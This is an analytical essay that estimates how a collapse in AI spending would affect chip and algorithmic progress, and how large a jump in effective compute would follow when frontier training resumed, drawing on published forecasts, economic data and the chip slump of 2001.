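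These figures are probably optimistic for a bust. Labs also need revenue to pay their staff and run models for customers, and a lab under pressure from its creditors might have to cut training to show a profit. Revenue could also fall if the crash caused a recession, as it probably would in the Gulf Times column's middle scenario. But the consultancy Capital Economics expects an AI retreat to slow the American economy without causing a recession, as long as customers keep buying AI services, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). That condition excludes the worst case for the labs, in which investment falls because demand is weaker than expected.

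Demand currently looks strong. Companies that rent out chips say customers are lined up for years, even as analysts trim their spending forecasts (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson 2026) describes neoclouds with record revenue growth that are spending far more cash than they take in. They have plenty of customers but are short of finance, which investors still sometimes supply. In December the trading firm Jane Street agreed to put another $3 billion into CoreWeave, on top of $1 billion in April.

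Long-term contracts should also slow any decline. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda. Such contracts reassure lenders and keep construction going through a bad year on the stock market, so a small downturn is less likely to spread. But they also make the neoclouds dependent on a few labs, which would make a large downturn more damaging. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, as OpenAI's did for two months in the autumn, it might be unable to honour all its commitments, and the lenders who had relied on them would lose money at the same time.

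Governments might pay for training if nobody else would. The United States and China both regard AI as important to national power, and either could finance a frontier lab for less than it spends on defence. But a subsidised lab would still need data centres, and American politics is currently making them harder to build. 何 attributes part of the cut in the Microsoft and Amazon forecasts to the tighter control of data centres expected after the midterms.

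Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a crash would only modestly change the timeline to advanced AI. The obvious objection is that short timelines depend on labs being able to raise enormous sums for data centres and researchers. His view has some support, because hardware and algorithmic progress at recent rates would offset even a 90% cut in training budgets within two years. It is less convincing if the bust also slows that progress. His view also implies a fairly small compute overhang.

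### How likely is a bust?

Published probabilities are scarce, and the best-defined one, Grunewald's 5% by 2030, dates from 2023. Grunewald thought the main question was whether AI would live up to investors' expectations, because earlier AI winters had followed broken promises. His forecast has held up well on that question, since Todd found that AI has progressed faster than almost everyone predicted. But Grunewald made it before the industry borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Debt can make spending collapse even if the technology works, because a company that is right about AI's value in 2032 could still go bankrupt in 2028.

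In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters said a funding winter in the next few years was possible but that they didn't expect one, though they gave no probability. They think AI companies are close to automating their own research and large parts of white-collar work, which would keep revenues and valuations growing very fast. A bust before transformative AI is therefore more likely the later transformative AI arrives. If it is two years away, there is little time for a bust and investors have good reason to keep funding AI companies, but if it is fifteen years away, the companies have to refinance many more times and investors have many more chances to lose patience.

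Credit markets give a much higher probability, but for a narrower event. Minevich cites a Reuters report of a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, or about 18% a year if the risk is constant. If that figure comes from the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt, as such figures usually do, it overstates the true risk, because insurers charge extra for bearing it. A default also wouldn't destroy any computing capacity. New owners could take over CoreWeave's data centres, and Nvidia has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity the company can't sell. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031, but he compares it to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, which ruined many investors without damaging the internet.

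Share prices have already fallen, and slower growth in spending is now the most likely next step. A cut in annual spending at some point before 2030 is quite plausible, since Bloomberg Intelligence expects little growth by 2028. A lasting fall of half or more is less likely than not, though a probability of 5% now looks too low. It would probably require the large cloud companies to retreat as well as the neoclouds, which is hard to imagine unless revenue falls far short of expectations. A complete halt is the least likely outcome, because one company like Google or one determined government could prevent it.

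If the nine big cloud companies halved their spending, they would still spend about as much as in 2025 or more, and labs trained frontier models without interruption that year. According to TrendForce, they spent about $465 billion in 2025 and roughly twice that in 2026, so halving the 2026 figure would return them to their 2025 budgets. Halving the $1.5 trillion expected in 2027 would leave about $750 billion.

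## How large a jump would follow if spending returned?

If companies stopped training frontier models for three years and then resumed at their old budgets, the first new model would have about 89 times the effective compute of the last one before the bust. If they instead cut their training budgets to a quarter, restoring them would produce only about a fourfold jump, because the companies would have used better chips and methods as these appeared. Both figures assume that chips and algorithms improve as fast during the bust as they did during the boom, but they may well improve more slowly.

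### A full halt and a partial cut

Let h be the factor by which price-performance grows each year, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows. Effective compute is E = S × H × A. If the budget S is the same before and after a halt of T years, only H and A have changed, so the new model exceeds the last one by

jump = hᵀ × aᵀ

Epoch AI's regularly updated summary, *Trends in AI* (2026), puts h at 1.49, based on the chips that companies have bought since 2023. A common estimate of a is 3, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5. With h = 1.49 and a = 3, three years of better chips multiply effective compute by 3.3 and three years of better algorithms by 27, for a combined factor of 89. On a log scale, algorithms contribute almost three-quarters of the jump.

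Now suppose that companies divide their training budgets by d instead of stopping. After t years of the bust, the frontier stands at

E = (h × a)ᵗ / d

relative to its old level. It regains that level when (h × a)ᵗ equals d. For a cut to a quarter, this takes about 11 months. After three years the frontier has reached 22 times its old level, and restoring the budget multiplies that by 4, to 89. AI ends up in the same place as after a full halt, but most of the progress has come gradually.

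*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training. With h at 1.4 and a at 2.8, the same $1,000 buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, or 60 times as much after three years. The paper compares this developer with a rival whose spending grows 3.6-fold every year. By the paper's formula, the rival's lead in performance grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because each further multiplication of compute improves a model by less.

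In general, the jump over the best existing model is whichever is smaller, d or (h × a)ᵀ. For a bust of three years:

| Cut in frontier training budgets | Time to regain the old level | Frontier just before the restart | Jump at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 45 times the old level | 2 times |
| 75% | 11 months | 22 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 18 months | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 37 months | 0.9 times | 89 times |
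| 100% | never | no new models | 89 times |

The full jump would therefore require every frontier developer to cut its training budget by about 99%. If investment fell by half, which is enough to count as a bust, and training budgets shrank by the same proportion, the jump would be only twofold.

### How does the jump compare with the boom?

An 89-fold jump in effective compute equals 20 months of growth at the boom's pace. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, so with a = 3, effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. After a three-year halt, the first new model would deliver those 20 months of progress at once, but AI would still be 16 months behind the old trend.

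Other estimates of the boom's speed are a little lower. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 12-fold a year, and the jump would be worth 1.8 years of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute at over 10-fold a year. It also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 and that its algorithms were about 80 times as efficient. Together, those gains multiply to about 800,000-fold, which is close to the total from three 89-fold jumps.

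If the boom had continued for those three years, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in total. The jump after a restart would be 38 times smaller (21 times if training compute had grown at the older rate of 4.1 times a year), entirely because of the missed growth in spending. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.49 to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so larger budgets must contribute the remaining factor of 3.36, which compounds to 38 over three years. Faster algorithmic progress wouldn't close the gap, because it would have raised the uninterrupted trend by just as much.

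The boom might not have kept up that pace, however, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of those chips has to double every year, which can't go on for long. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the boom would raise effective compute 7.5-fold a year, the jump would be worth 2.2 years of progress, and the restart would fall short of the trend by a factor of less than 5. So if the boom was about to slow anyway, less progress is lost to a bust, and the jump at the restart is larger relative to the boom's yearly progress.

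An earlier overhang may offer a precedent. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that one existed between about 2010 and 2018, when researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available. Training compute at the frontier grew about 7-fold a year until mid-2020, but only about 4-fold a year when measured from 2018. If that explanation is right, developers used up the overhang over several years of fast growth rather than all at once. Those developers were still learning that larger models worked better. Labs restarting after a bust would already know this, so they might scale up faster, but the formulas leave out any delays in restarting.

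### How uncertain is the figure of 89?

The three-year jump is very sensitive to both growth rates, because three years of growth cubes any error in them. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for *h* runs from 1.36 to 1.66, which gives a three-year jump of 68-fold to about 120-fold. The uncertainty about algorithms is much wider. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. At 60, a halt of a single year would produce an 89-fold jump. If algorithms improved less than 3-fold a year, the jump would be smaller.

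It's also unclear whether all of *a* would carry over to a restart. *GATE* points out that algorithmic progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at creating new ones. Suppose researchers learn during a halt to match the last frontier model with a twenty-seventh of the compute. At full scale, the same methods might not work as well as 27 times the compute would, in which case 89 is too high.

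### Longer busts and larger budgets

Companies might return with more money than before. If the new budget is b times the old one, the jump is b times as large. The table compares halts of different lengths with an uninterrupted boom.

| Length of halt | Restart at the old budget | Restart at four times the old budget | Boom at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 times | 18 times | 15 times |
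| 2 years | 20 times | 80 times | 225 times |
| 3 years | 89 times | 357 times | 3,400 times |
| 5 years | 1,800 times | 7,100 times | 760,000 times |

If spending returned after one year, a budget four times the old one would exceed the old trend, under which spending would have grown 3.36-fold. After three years, it would take a budget 38 times the old one. If the last big run before the bust cost $1 billion, the next would have to cost $38 billion, which seems hard to raise from investors who have just been through a crash.

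The length of the bust matters much less if spending is only partly cut. Once the frontier has regained its old level, the jump is d × b, however long the bust lasted. If spending fell to a quarter of its old level for five years, the jump would still be fourfold at the old budget, or 16-fold at four times that budget. A very large jump therefore requires a halt that is both long and nearly complete, but the longer the halt, the less plausible it is that chips and algorithms would keep improving at boom rates without the boom's spending.

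### How far would the jump take AI?

The size of the jump depends on how much harder it is to build AI that can do all of the world's work than AI that can do a substantial part of it. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Tom Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that businesses would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

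Davidson's best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four orders of magnitude more. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. When he ran his full model many times with varying assumptions, the median gap was about 3.3 orders of magnitude. A set of slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a median of about 3.5.

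These numbers rest on weak evidence, as Davidson acknowledges. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude in total. A comparison with human brains suggests a much smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, and by what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would go with 120 more. Depending on how brain size translates into training compute, that implies a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. But the IQ comparison doesn't account for AI being far better at some tasks than others, which means AI might automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest.

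An 89-fold jump is 1.95 orders of magnitude, about half of Davidson's best guess for the gap (four orders of magnitude) and three-fifths of his model's median (3.3). At h = 1.49 and a = 3, a halt would have to last about six years for the restart to cross the larger gap in one step, or about five years for the smaller one. A halt of only 18 months would be enough to cross a gap of one order of magnitude. The fourfold jump after a partial cut is 0.6 orders of magnitude, which makes little difference unless the gap is very small.

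This assumes that AI has just reached the 20% mark when the bust begins, which is unlikely. Davidson estimates that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so investors would have little reason to abandon it. A bust is more likely while AI is still short of that mark, and part of the jump would then be used up in reaching it. If AI were one order of magnitude short, an 89-fold jump would carry it past the mark and about a quarter of the way across a gap of four orders of magnitude. If the gap were only one order of magnitude, the same jump would carry AI almost all the way across, from a product that had disappointed investors to one that could do nearly any cognitive task.

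That would be a fast takeoff, similar to the fastest in Davidson's model. Takeoffs of under a year mostly happen in that model when the gap is small and developers can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips that they use for the largest training run. The boom would have raised that share, but a long halt in frontier training would lower it, so developers could raise it again even if the total number of chips didn't grow.

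### Where does an estimate of 32,000 come from?

Logan Zoellner reached a far larger figure in a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post which argues that AI wouldn't quickly catch up after a pause in large training runs. He imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards. The RTX 4090 ran AI models four times as well as the 3090, so he assumed each new generation would bring another fourfold gain, or 64-fold in all. He assumed that algorithms would improve at least as much, which raised the total to 4,096-fold. He also assumed that the most a developer would spend on one run would double each year, which added a factor of 8 and brought the total to about 32,000-fold.

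| Source of the jump | Zoellner's assumption | With h = 1.49, a = 3 and the old budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 64 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Budget | 8 | 1 |
| Total | about 32,000 | 89 |

Hardware makes the most difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell and GeForce RTX 50-Series GPUs* lists new generations of Nvidia's gaming cards in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, so three generations would take about six years. Three years would bring one and a half generations, for a gain of 8 instead of 64. Even 8 is too high here, because a card that runs AI models four times as fast doesn't necessarily supply four times as much training compute per dollar. Replacing Zoellner's hardware figure with Epoch AI's h, and changing nothing else, reduces his total to about 1,700.

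His figure for algorithms is much easier to defend. It amounts to 4-fold growth a year, which is close to the 3.5-fold growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and near the bottom of the published range.

The growing budget is the assumption that fits a bust worst, because in a bust the willingness to spend has by definition already collapsed. It suits a legal pause better, since developers may become steadily keener to train the next model while they wait. The post's author doubted the assumption even for a pause, asking whether labs' willingness to spend would keep rising along a smooth exponential and whether Nvidia would plan its products without regard to demand. Zoellner answered that Nvidia also sells cards to gamers and that people would want more and more chips to run existing models. Without the growing budget, and with Epoch AI's h, Zoellner's estimate falls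 to about 210. The remaining difference from 89 comes from his slightly faster algorithms.

### Would the new model seem 89 times better?

It wouldn't, at least by the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. This measure, called loss, is lower for better models. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Multiplying C by 89 halves the rest of the error. A fourfold jump removes 19% of it, three more years of boom would remove 72%, and Zoellner's 32,000 would remove 80%. On this measure, estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred are not very far apart. Gundlach and colleagues also modelled what would happen if growth in frontier training slowed or stopped after five years, and found that it barely changed the gap between the frontier and their $1,000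 developer.

But labs now train frontier models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, as well as to predict text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their results hold for this kind of training. A modest improvement in accuracy can also matter a lot for long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a five-step task about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about 33% of the time. That improvement might well win customers who wouldn't have paid for the older model.

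## Would AI chips keep getting cheaper during a bust?

AI chips would probably keep getting cheaper for the first two or three years of a bust, because chipmakers have already developed much of what they plan to sell then. After that, progress would slow if AI spending stayed low. Buyers could also save money as chip sellers cut prices and failed firms sold their machines, but those savings would happen only once.

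### How fast have chips been getting cheaper?

Epoch AI based its figure of 49% a year on 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it added up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, to compare chips that work at different precisions. Performance per dollar rose about two and a half times over the three years. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives the 49%, with an interval of 36% to 66%.

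Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The faster growth came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Blackwell chips went from a fifth of spending at the end of 2024 to almost four-fifths a year later.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 | Market price |
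| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | Market price |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | Market price |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | Market price |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's own cost |

Performance per dollar improves much more slowly within a chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by about 8% a year after inflation. Three years at that rate would bring a 1.3-fold improvement, compared with 3.3-fold at the boom's rate. Most of the 49% annual gain therefore depends on investment in the next generation. Nvidia has to design the new chips, and its suppliers have to equip factories to make them, before the first sale. Companies that expect few buyers might well delay that investment.

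But chips were improving before the boom. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis that found the computing speed a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. The boom may not explain the whole difference between 32% and 49%. Epoch AI also finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years. AI was a much smaller business for most of that time.

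### Which savings would last?

New designs and manufacturing processes bring lasting gains, because each generation builds on the one before. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans to follow its current 2-nanometre process with one called A14 in 2028. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that A14 would cut power use by 25–30% at the same speed and fit nearly 20% more onto a chip. Those gains are modest next to 49% a year, so much of the improvement has to come from how companies design and connect chips.

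Lower profit margins can also make chips cheaper. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so a chip it sells for $100 costs it about $25. If weak demand forced the price down to $50, a dollar would buy twice as much computation, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress at the boom's rate. Nvidia couldn't sell below cost for long, so lower margins could at most roughly quadruple the computation a dollar buys. Nvidia could also raise its prices again once demand recovered, so the price cuts would help labs that trained during the bust more than labs that waited for it to end.

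Google's TPU v6e, one of the AI chips it designs for itself, gives a sense of how large margins are. Measured by what Google pays its manufacturing partners, it delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, against an average of 1.4 × 10¹² for all AI chips bought in late 2025. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors the TPU, because the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. If Google added a margin like Nvidia's, the v6e would cost about four times as much and deliver roughly 0.9 × 10¹² per dollar, below the average. The TPU's apparent advantage could therefore come entirely from leaving out that margin.

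Chips left stranded when their owners fail are another source of cheap compute. If a bankrupt neocloud's lenders sold its chips for a quarter of the original price, the buyer would get four times as much computation per dollar. But the sale wouldn't add to the world's supply of chips, and a buyer who wanted more than the failed firms owned would have to buy new ones.

Cheap used chips could also slow the development of new ones. A lab that can buy a one-year-old chip for a quarter of the price has little reason to order the latest model, so Nvidia would lose sales while deciding how much to spend on the next generation, and might spend less. Compute could then be very cheap in the first year of a bust but more expensive by the fifth than it would have been without the glut.

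### Does chip progress depend on AI spending?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that progress in AI chips depends on demand from AI companies. Its closest precedent for an overhang is the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963 and then rose rapidly when drivers put jet engines in their cars. Jet engines had improved in the meantime because air forces and airlines wanted them. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines. But AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, so these chips would probably improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them.

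RobertM makes a similar argument in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, and adds that chipmakers had let a shortage develop even while demand was booming. He reasons that companies this cautious would invest even less after losing their biggest customers. One commenter replied that a shortage might only show that factories take a long time to build.

AI's share of the market has grown a lot since both pieces appeared. Data centres now provide 93% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, or $107.6 billion. TSMC depends less on AI. Chips for high-performance computing made up 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that category also includes ordinary processors. AI accelerators alone made up a percentage in the "high teens" in 2025, according to a transcript on SemiWiki. AI's share for 2026 must lie between the two. Smartphones contribute another 22% of TSMC's revenue, and phone makers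 want better manufacturing processes too.

Even so, Nvidia could lose most of its AI sales and still afford its research. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter. At its present margin, $12.3 billion of revenue would cover them, so sales could fall by almost 90% before Nvidia had to cut those expenses. If lower prices also reduced its margin to 50%, sales could still fall by 84%. At the present margin, the $8.2 billion a quarter it earns in revenue outside data centres would cover about two-thirds of those expenses.

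Nvidia also did not need today's revenue to develop today's chips. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Blackwell chips were on sale by late 2024, so Nvidia must have done much of the design work when the market was far smaller. If its data-centre revenue halved, its total revenue would be $62 billion a quarter, still more than it was a year earlier.

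Nvidia's promises to other companies are a bigger worry. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three years of its current production costs. If suppliers held Nvidia to these contracts, they could keep investing for a while, but Nvidia would have to pay for chips and parts it couldn't sell. It might also have to honour its guarantee of OpenAI's lease payments. Nvidia might therefore run short of cash even though it can easily afford its researchers.

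### How much has the industry already paid for?

Wei says developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two improved versions in 2029. If a bust began in 2027, most of the research behind these processes would be finished, but the ones due in the early 2030s would be at risk. This supports the argument, made in another reply to RobertM, that existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years after demand fell.

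TSMC is also spending heavily on factories. It has budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026, up from the $40.9 billion it reported for 2025 (TSMC, 2026). *台积电法说会* (Zhang) reports that in October TSMC kept to that budget and had nearly 25 construction projects under way. TSMC had $110 billion in cash and securities in June, so it wouldn't need to borrow to finish the most advanced projects. But it might choose to wait. When an analyst asked when its new Arizona factories would open, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

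Building factories more slowly would reduce the number of new chips more than their quality. TSMC could introduce its A14 process on time in one factory and postpone the other factories planned for it. Price-performance would keep improving for anyone who could get the chips, even if production took years to return to its old volume.

Running existing models would also sustain some demand. Companies that sell AI services want chips that lower the cost of answering each request, especially during a price war. Governments might also step in. TSMC credits federal, state and city authorities with supporting its investment in Arizona, which now totals $265 billion. China has a strong motive to fund its own chips, since Nvidia assumes in its latest forecast that it will sell no data-centre processors there. But state money is better at keeping factories and research going than at making chips cheap,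 because a government that wants a secure domestic supply may accept higher prices.

### What happened after the crash of 2001?

The technology crash of 2001 is a useful test because spending on chips and chip factories fell sharply and economists have studied what happened to prices. World chip revenue fell by a third that year, to $152 billion, according to The Independent. Chipmakers' capital spending fell 29%, and sales of chipmaking equipment fell from $39.9 billion to $25.2 billion (Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002)). By the last quarter of 2001, capital spending was 60% lower than a year earlier, according to an analyst in Semiconductor Digest's *2002 capex*.

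*Chip Making Equipment Sales Slide* (Singer, 2003) reports that equipment sales fell further the next year, to $18.5 billion, less than half their 2000 level, as chipmakers shelved projects and cancelled orders. Part of the fall was a correction of earlier excess, which a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) blamed on heavy spending on new plants by foundries, companies like TSMC that make chips for others.

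Chips kept getting cheaper during the 2001 slump. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) compare several price indexes for microprocessors, the main chips in computers, and all of them fall rapidly through 2004. Research held up better than construction. Laser Focus World reported that construction starts on new chip factories fell from $7 billion in July 2000 to less than $2 billion in 2001, but its article was titled *Technology development efforts are still climbing*. Research also held up in 2019, when memory-chip revenue fell by a third. Chipmakers' research budgets rose from 13.0% of sales in 2018 to 14.6% in 2019 (Semiconductor Digest), so they cut research by less than their sales fell.

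Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that chip prices in general fell more slowly after 2001 than in the late 1990s, but found no matching slowdown in technology. They attribute the swings in price partly to changes in profit margins. Intel's markup on microprocessors shrank substantially in the 1990s, which helped to bring prices down, according to Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*. Once a markup stops shrinking, as it eventually must, prices fall only as fast as costs do.

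The crash may also have done damage that took longer to appear. VLSI Research (2005) warned that a flat market had forced toolmakers to cap their research spending, leaving chipmakers to carry more of the research burden. This warning came four years after the crash began, about the delay we would expect if new processes take five years or more to develop.

The record after 2001 therefore supports the view that chips would keep improving through a short bust. But the best evidence on prices concerns microprocessors, and their largest maker, Intel, lost only an estimated 22% of its revenue in 2001 because people still bought computers. Nvidia would lose 46% of its revenue if data-centre sales halved, and far more if frontier training and construction stopped altogether.

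If spending fell by half for three years, it seems reasonable to expect chip price-performance to improve by between 32% a year, the older rate, and 49%, the boom's rate. The total improvement would be 2.3- to 3.3-fold. If spending stopped completely, Nvidia might postpone its next generation of chips, and the improvement could be as low as 1.3-fold. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, the combined gain from chips and algorithms after three years would then be 34-fold, instead of 89-fold at the boom's rate.

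### How long would stranded chips stay useful?

Chips wear out, but slowly enough for most to survive a short bust. If one in ten failed each year and nobody replaced them, 73% would still work after three years and 59% after five. Failures matter more for training than for answering customers' requests, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together.

Most chips would probably become obsolete before they broke. An owner who bought a chip cheaply can ignore its original price and keep running it as long as the electricity and upkeep cost less than switching to a newer one. Suppose a chip cost $26,000 new and costs $2,000 a year to run. Suppose also that newer hardware does the same work for half the running cost, lasts five years and gets cheaper at the boom's rate:

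| Age of the old chip | Yearly cost of the old chip | Yearly cost of new hardware, including purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| 4 years | $2,000 | $2,050 |
| 5 years | $2,000 | $1,700 |

With these invented running costs, the old chip is worth keeping for about four years. Expensive electricity would shorten that, since newer chips do more work per watt. Slower chip progress would lengthen it, and if the bust stopped Nvidia from releasing better chips, the old ones might stay in use until they failed.

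Stranded chips would therefore still be worth something to a lab that resumed training after two or three years. But their new owners would have rented many of them out to run existing models, and the lab would have to outbid those customers. The chips would also be no faster than before the bust, so the lab would benefit only from lower prices and better algorithms.

Half-built data centres would age differently, because developers usually install the chips last. An abandoned project would mostly consist of land, a building and perhaps a power connection, all of which can last for decades. The best sites would probably sell quickly. Google and the other large cloud companies could finish them with their own cash, and might pay less than it would cost to start again. A site with no power connection and no customers could stand empty for the whole bust. Even a finished building might need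 new cooling and wiring to hold the chips of 2030, because newer machines pack more computing power and heat into each rack.

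## Would algorithms keep improving with less money and compute?

Algorithms would probably keep improving during a bust, but much more slowly than in the boom. By the usual estimate, they become about three times as efficient every year, or 27 times as efficient over three years. But labs reached that rate while greatly increasing their numbers of researchers and chips. In a standard model of research, algorithms improve only about fourfold over three years if experimental compute stays fixed. The jump after a three-year halt in frontier training would then be about 14-fold instead of 89-fold, or about 7-fold if labs also lost three-quarters of their experimental compute.

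### How fast have algorithms been improving?

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year.

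Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also found a factor of about three a year, but for running models rather than training them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To separate better algorithms from price competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't add much of a markup. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

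The agreement between these figures may mean little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that such figures measure different things, and that the savings in running costs come mostly from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a better model to copy. If nobody trained new frontier models, it would keep making existing abilities cheaper to run for a while, but would add little to the first big model trained after a restart.

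Anson Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that software improves about tenfold a year when post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text) is included. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and he doesn't trust any single number very much. He admits that his earlier work treated all labs as having equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress much lower or much higher.

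Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead of collecting old results. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they gave an improvement of only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han offer several reasons why this is below threefold, including that some methods help only large models.

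| Estimate | What improved | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to train a model that predicts text equally well | 3 | 1.5–64, after a later update |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Compute to train a model that can do equally long software tasks | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Computation needed to run a model with the same benchmark score | 3 | not given |
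| Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han | Compute to train a small model with public methods | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The last row is probably the closest guide to what researchers without large budgets could do. Three years at that rate would bring a 3.9-fold gain. But the recipes and datasets come from boom years, and many of their creators were well funded.

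### Why might progress slow in a bust?

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a lot but can only be discovered once. Labs have kept up their pace by adding staff and compute. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, and its compute also grew quickly. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would slow, even without layoffs.

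Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker put this into an equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E here stands for experimental compute, not effective compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra compute speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling compute doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because some of the extra experiments duplicate each other. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed amount of compute improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

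When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with a measure of capability from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, and labs keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

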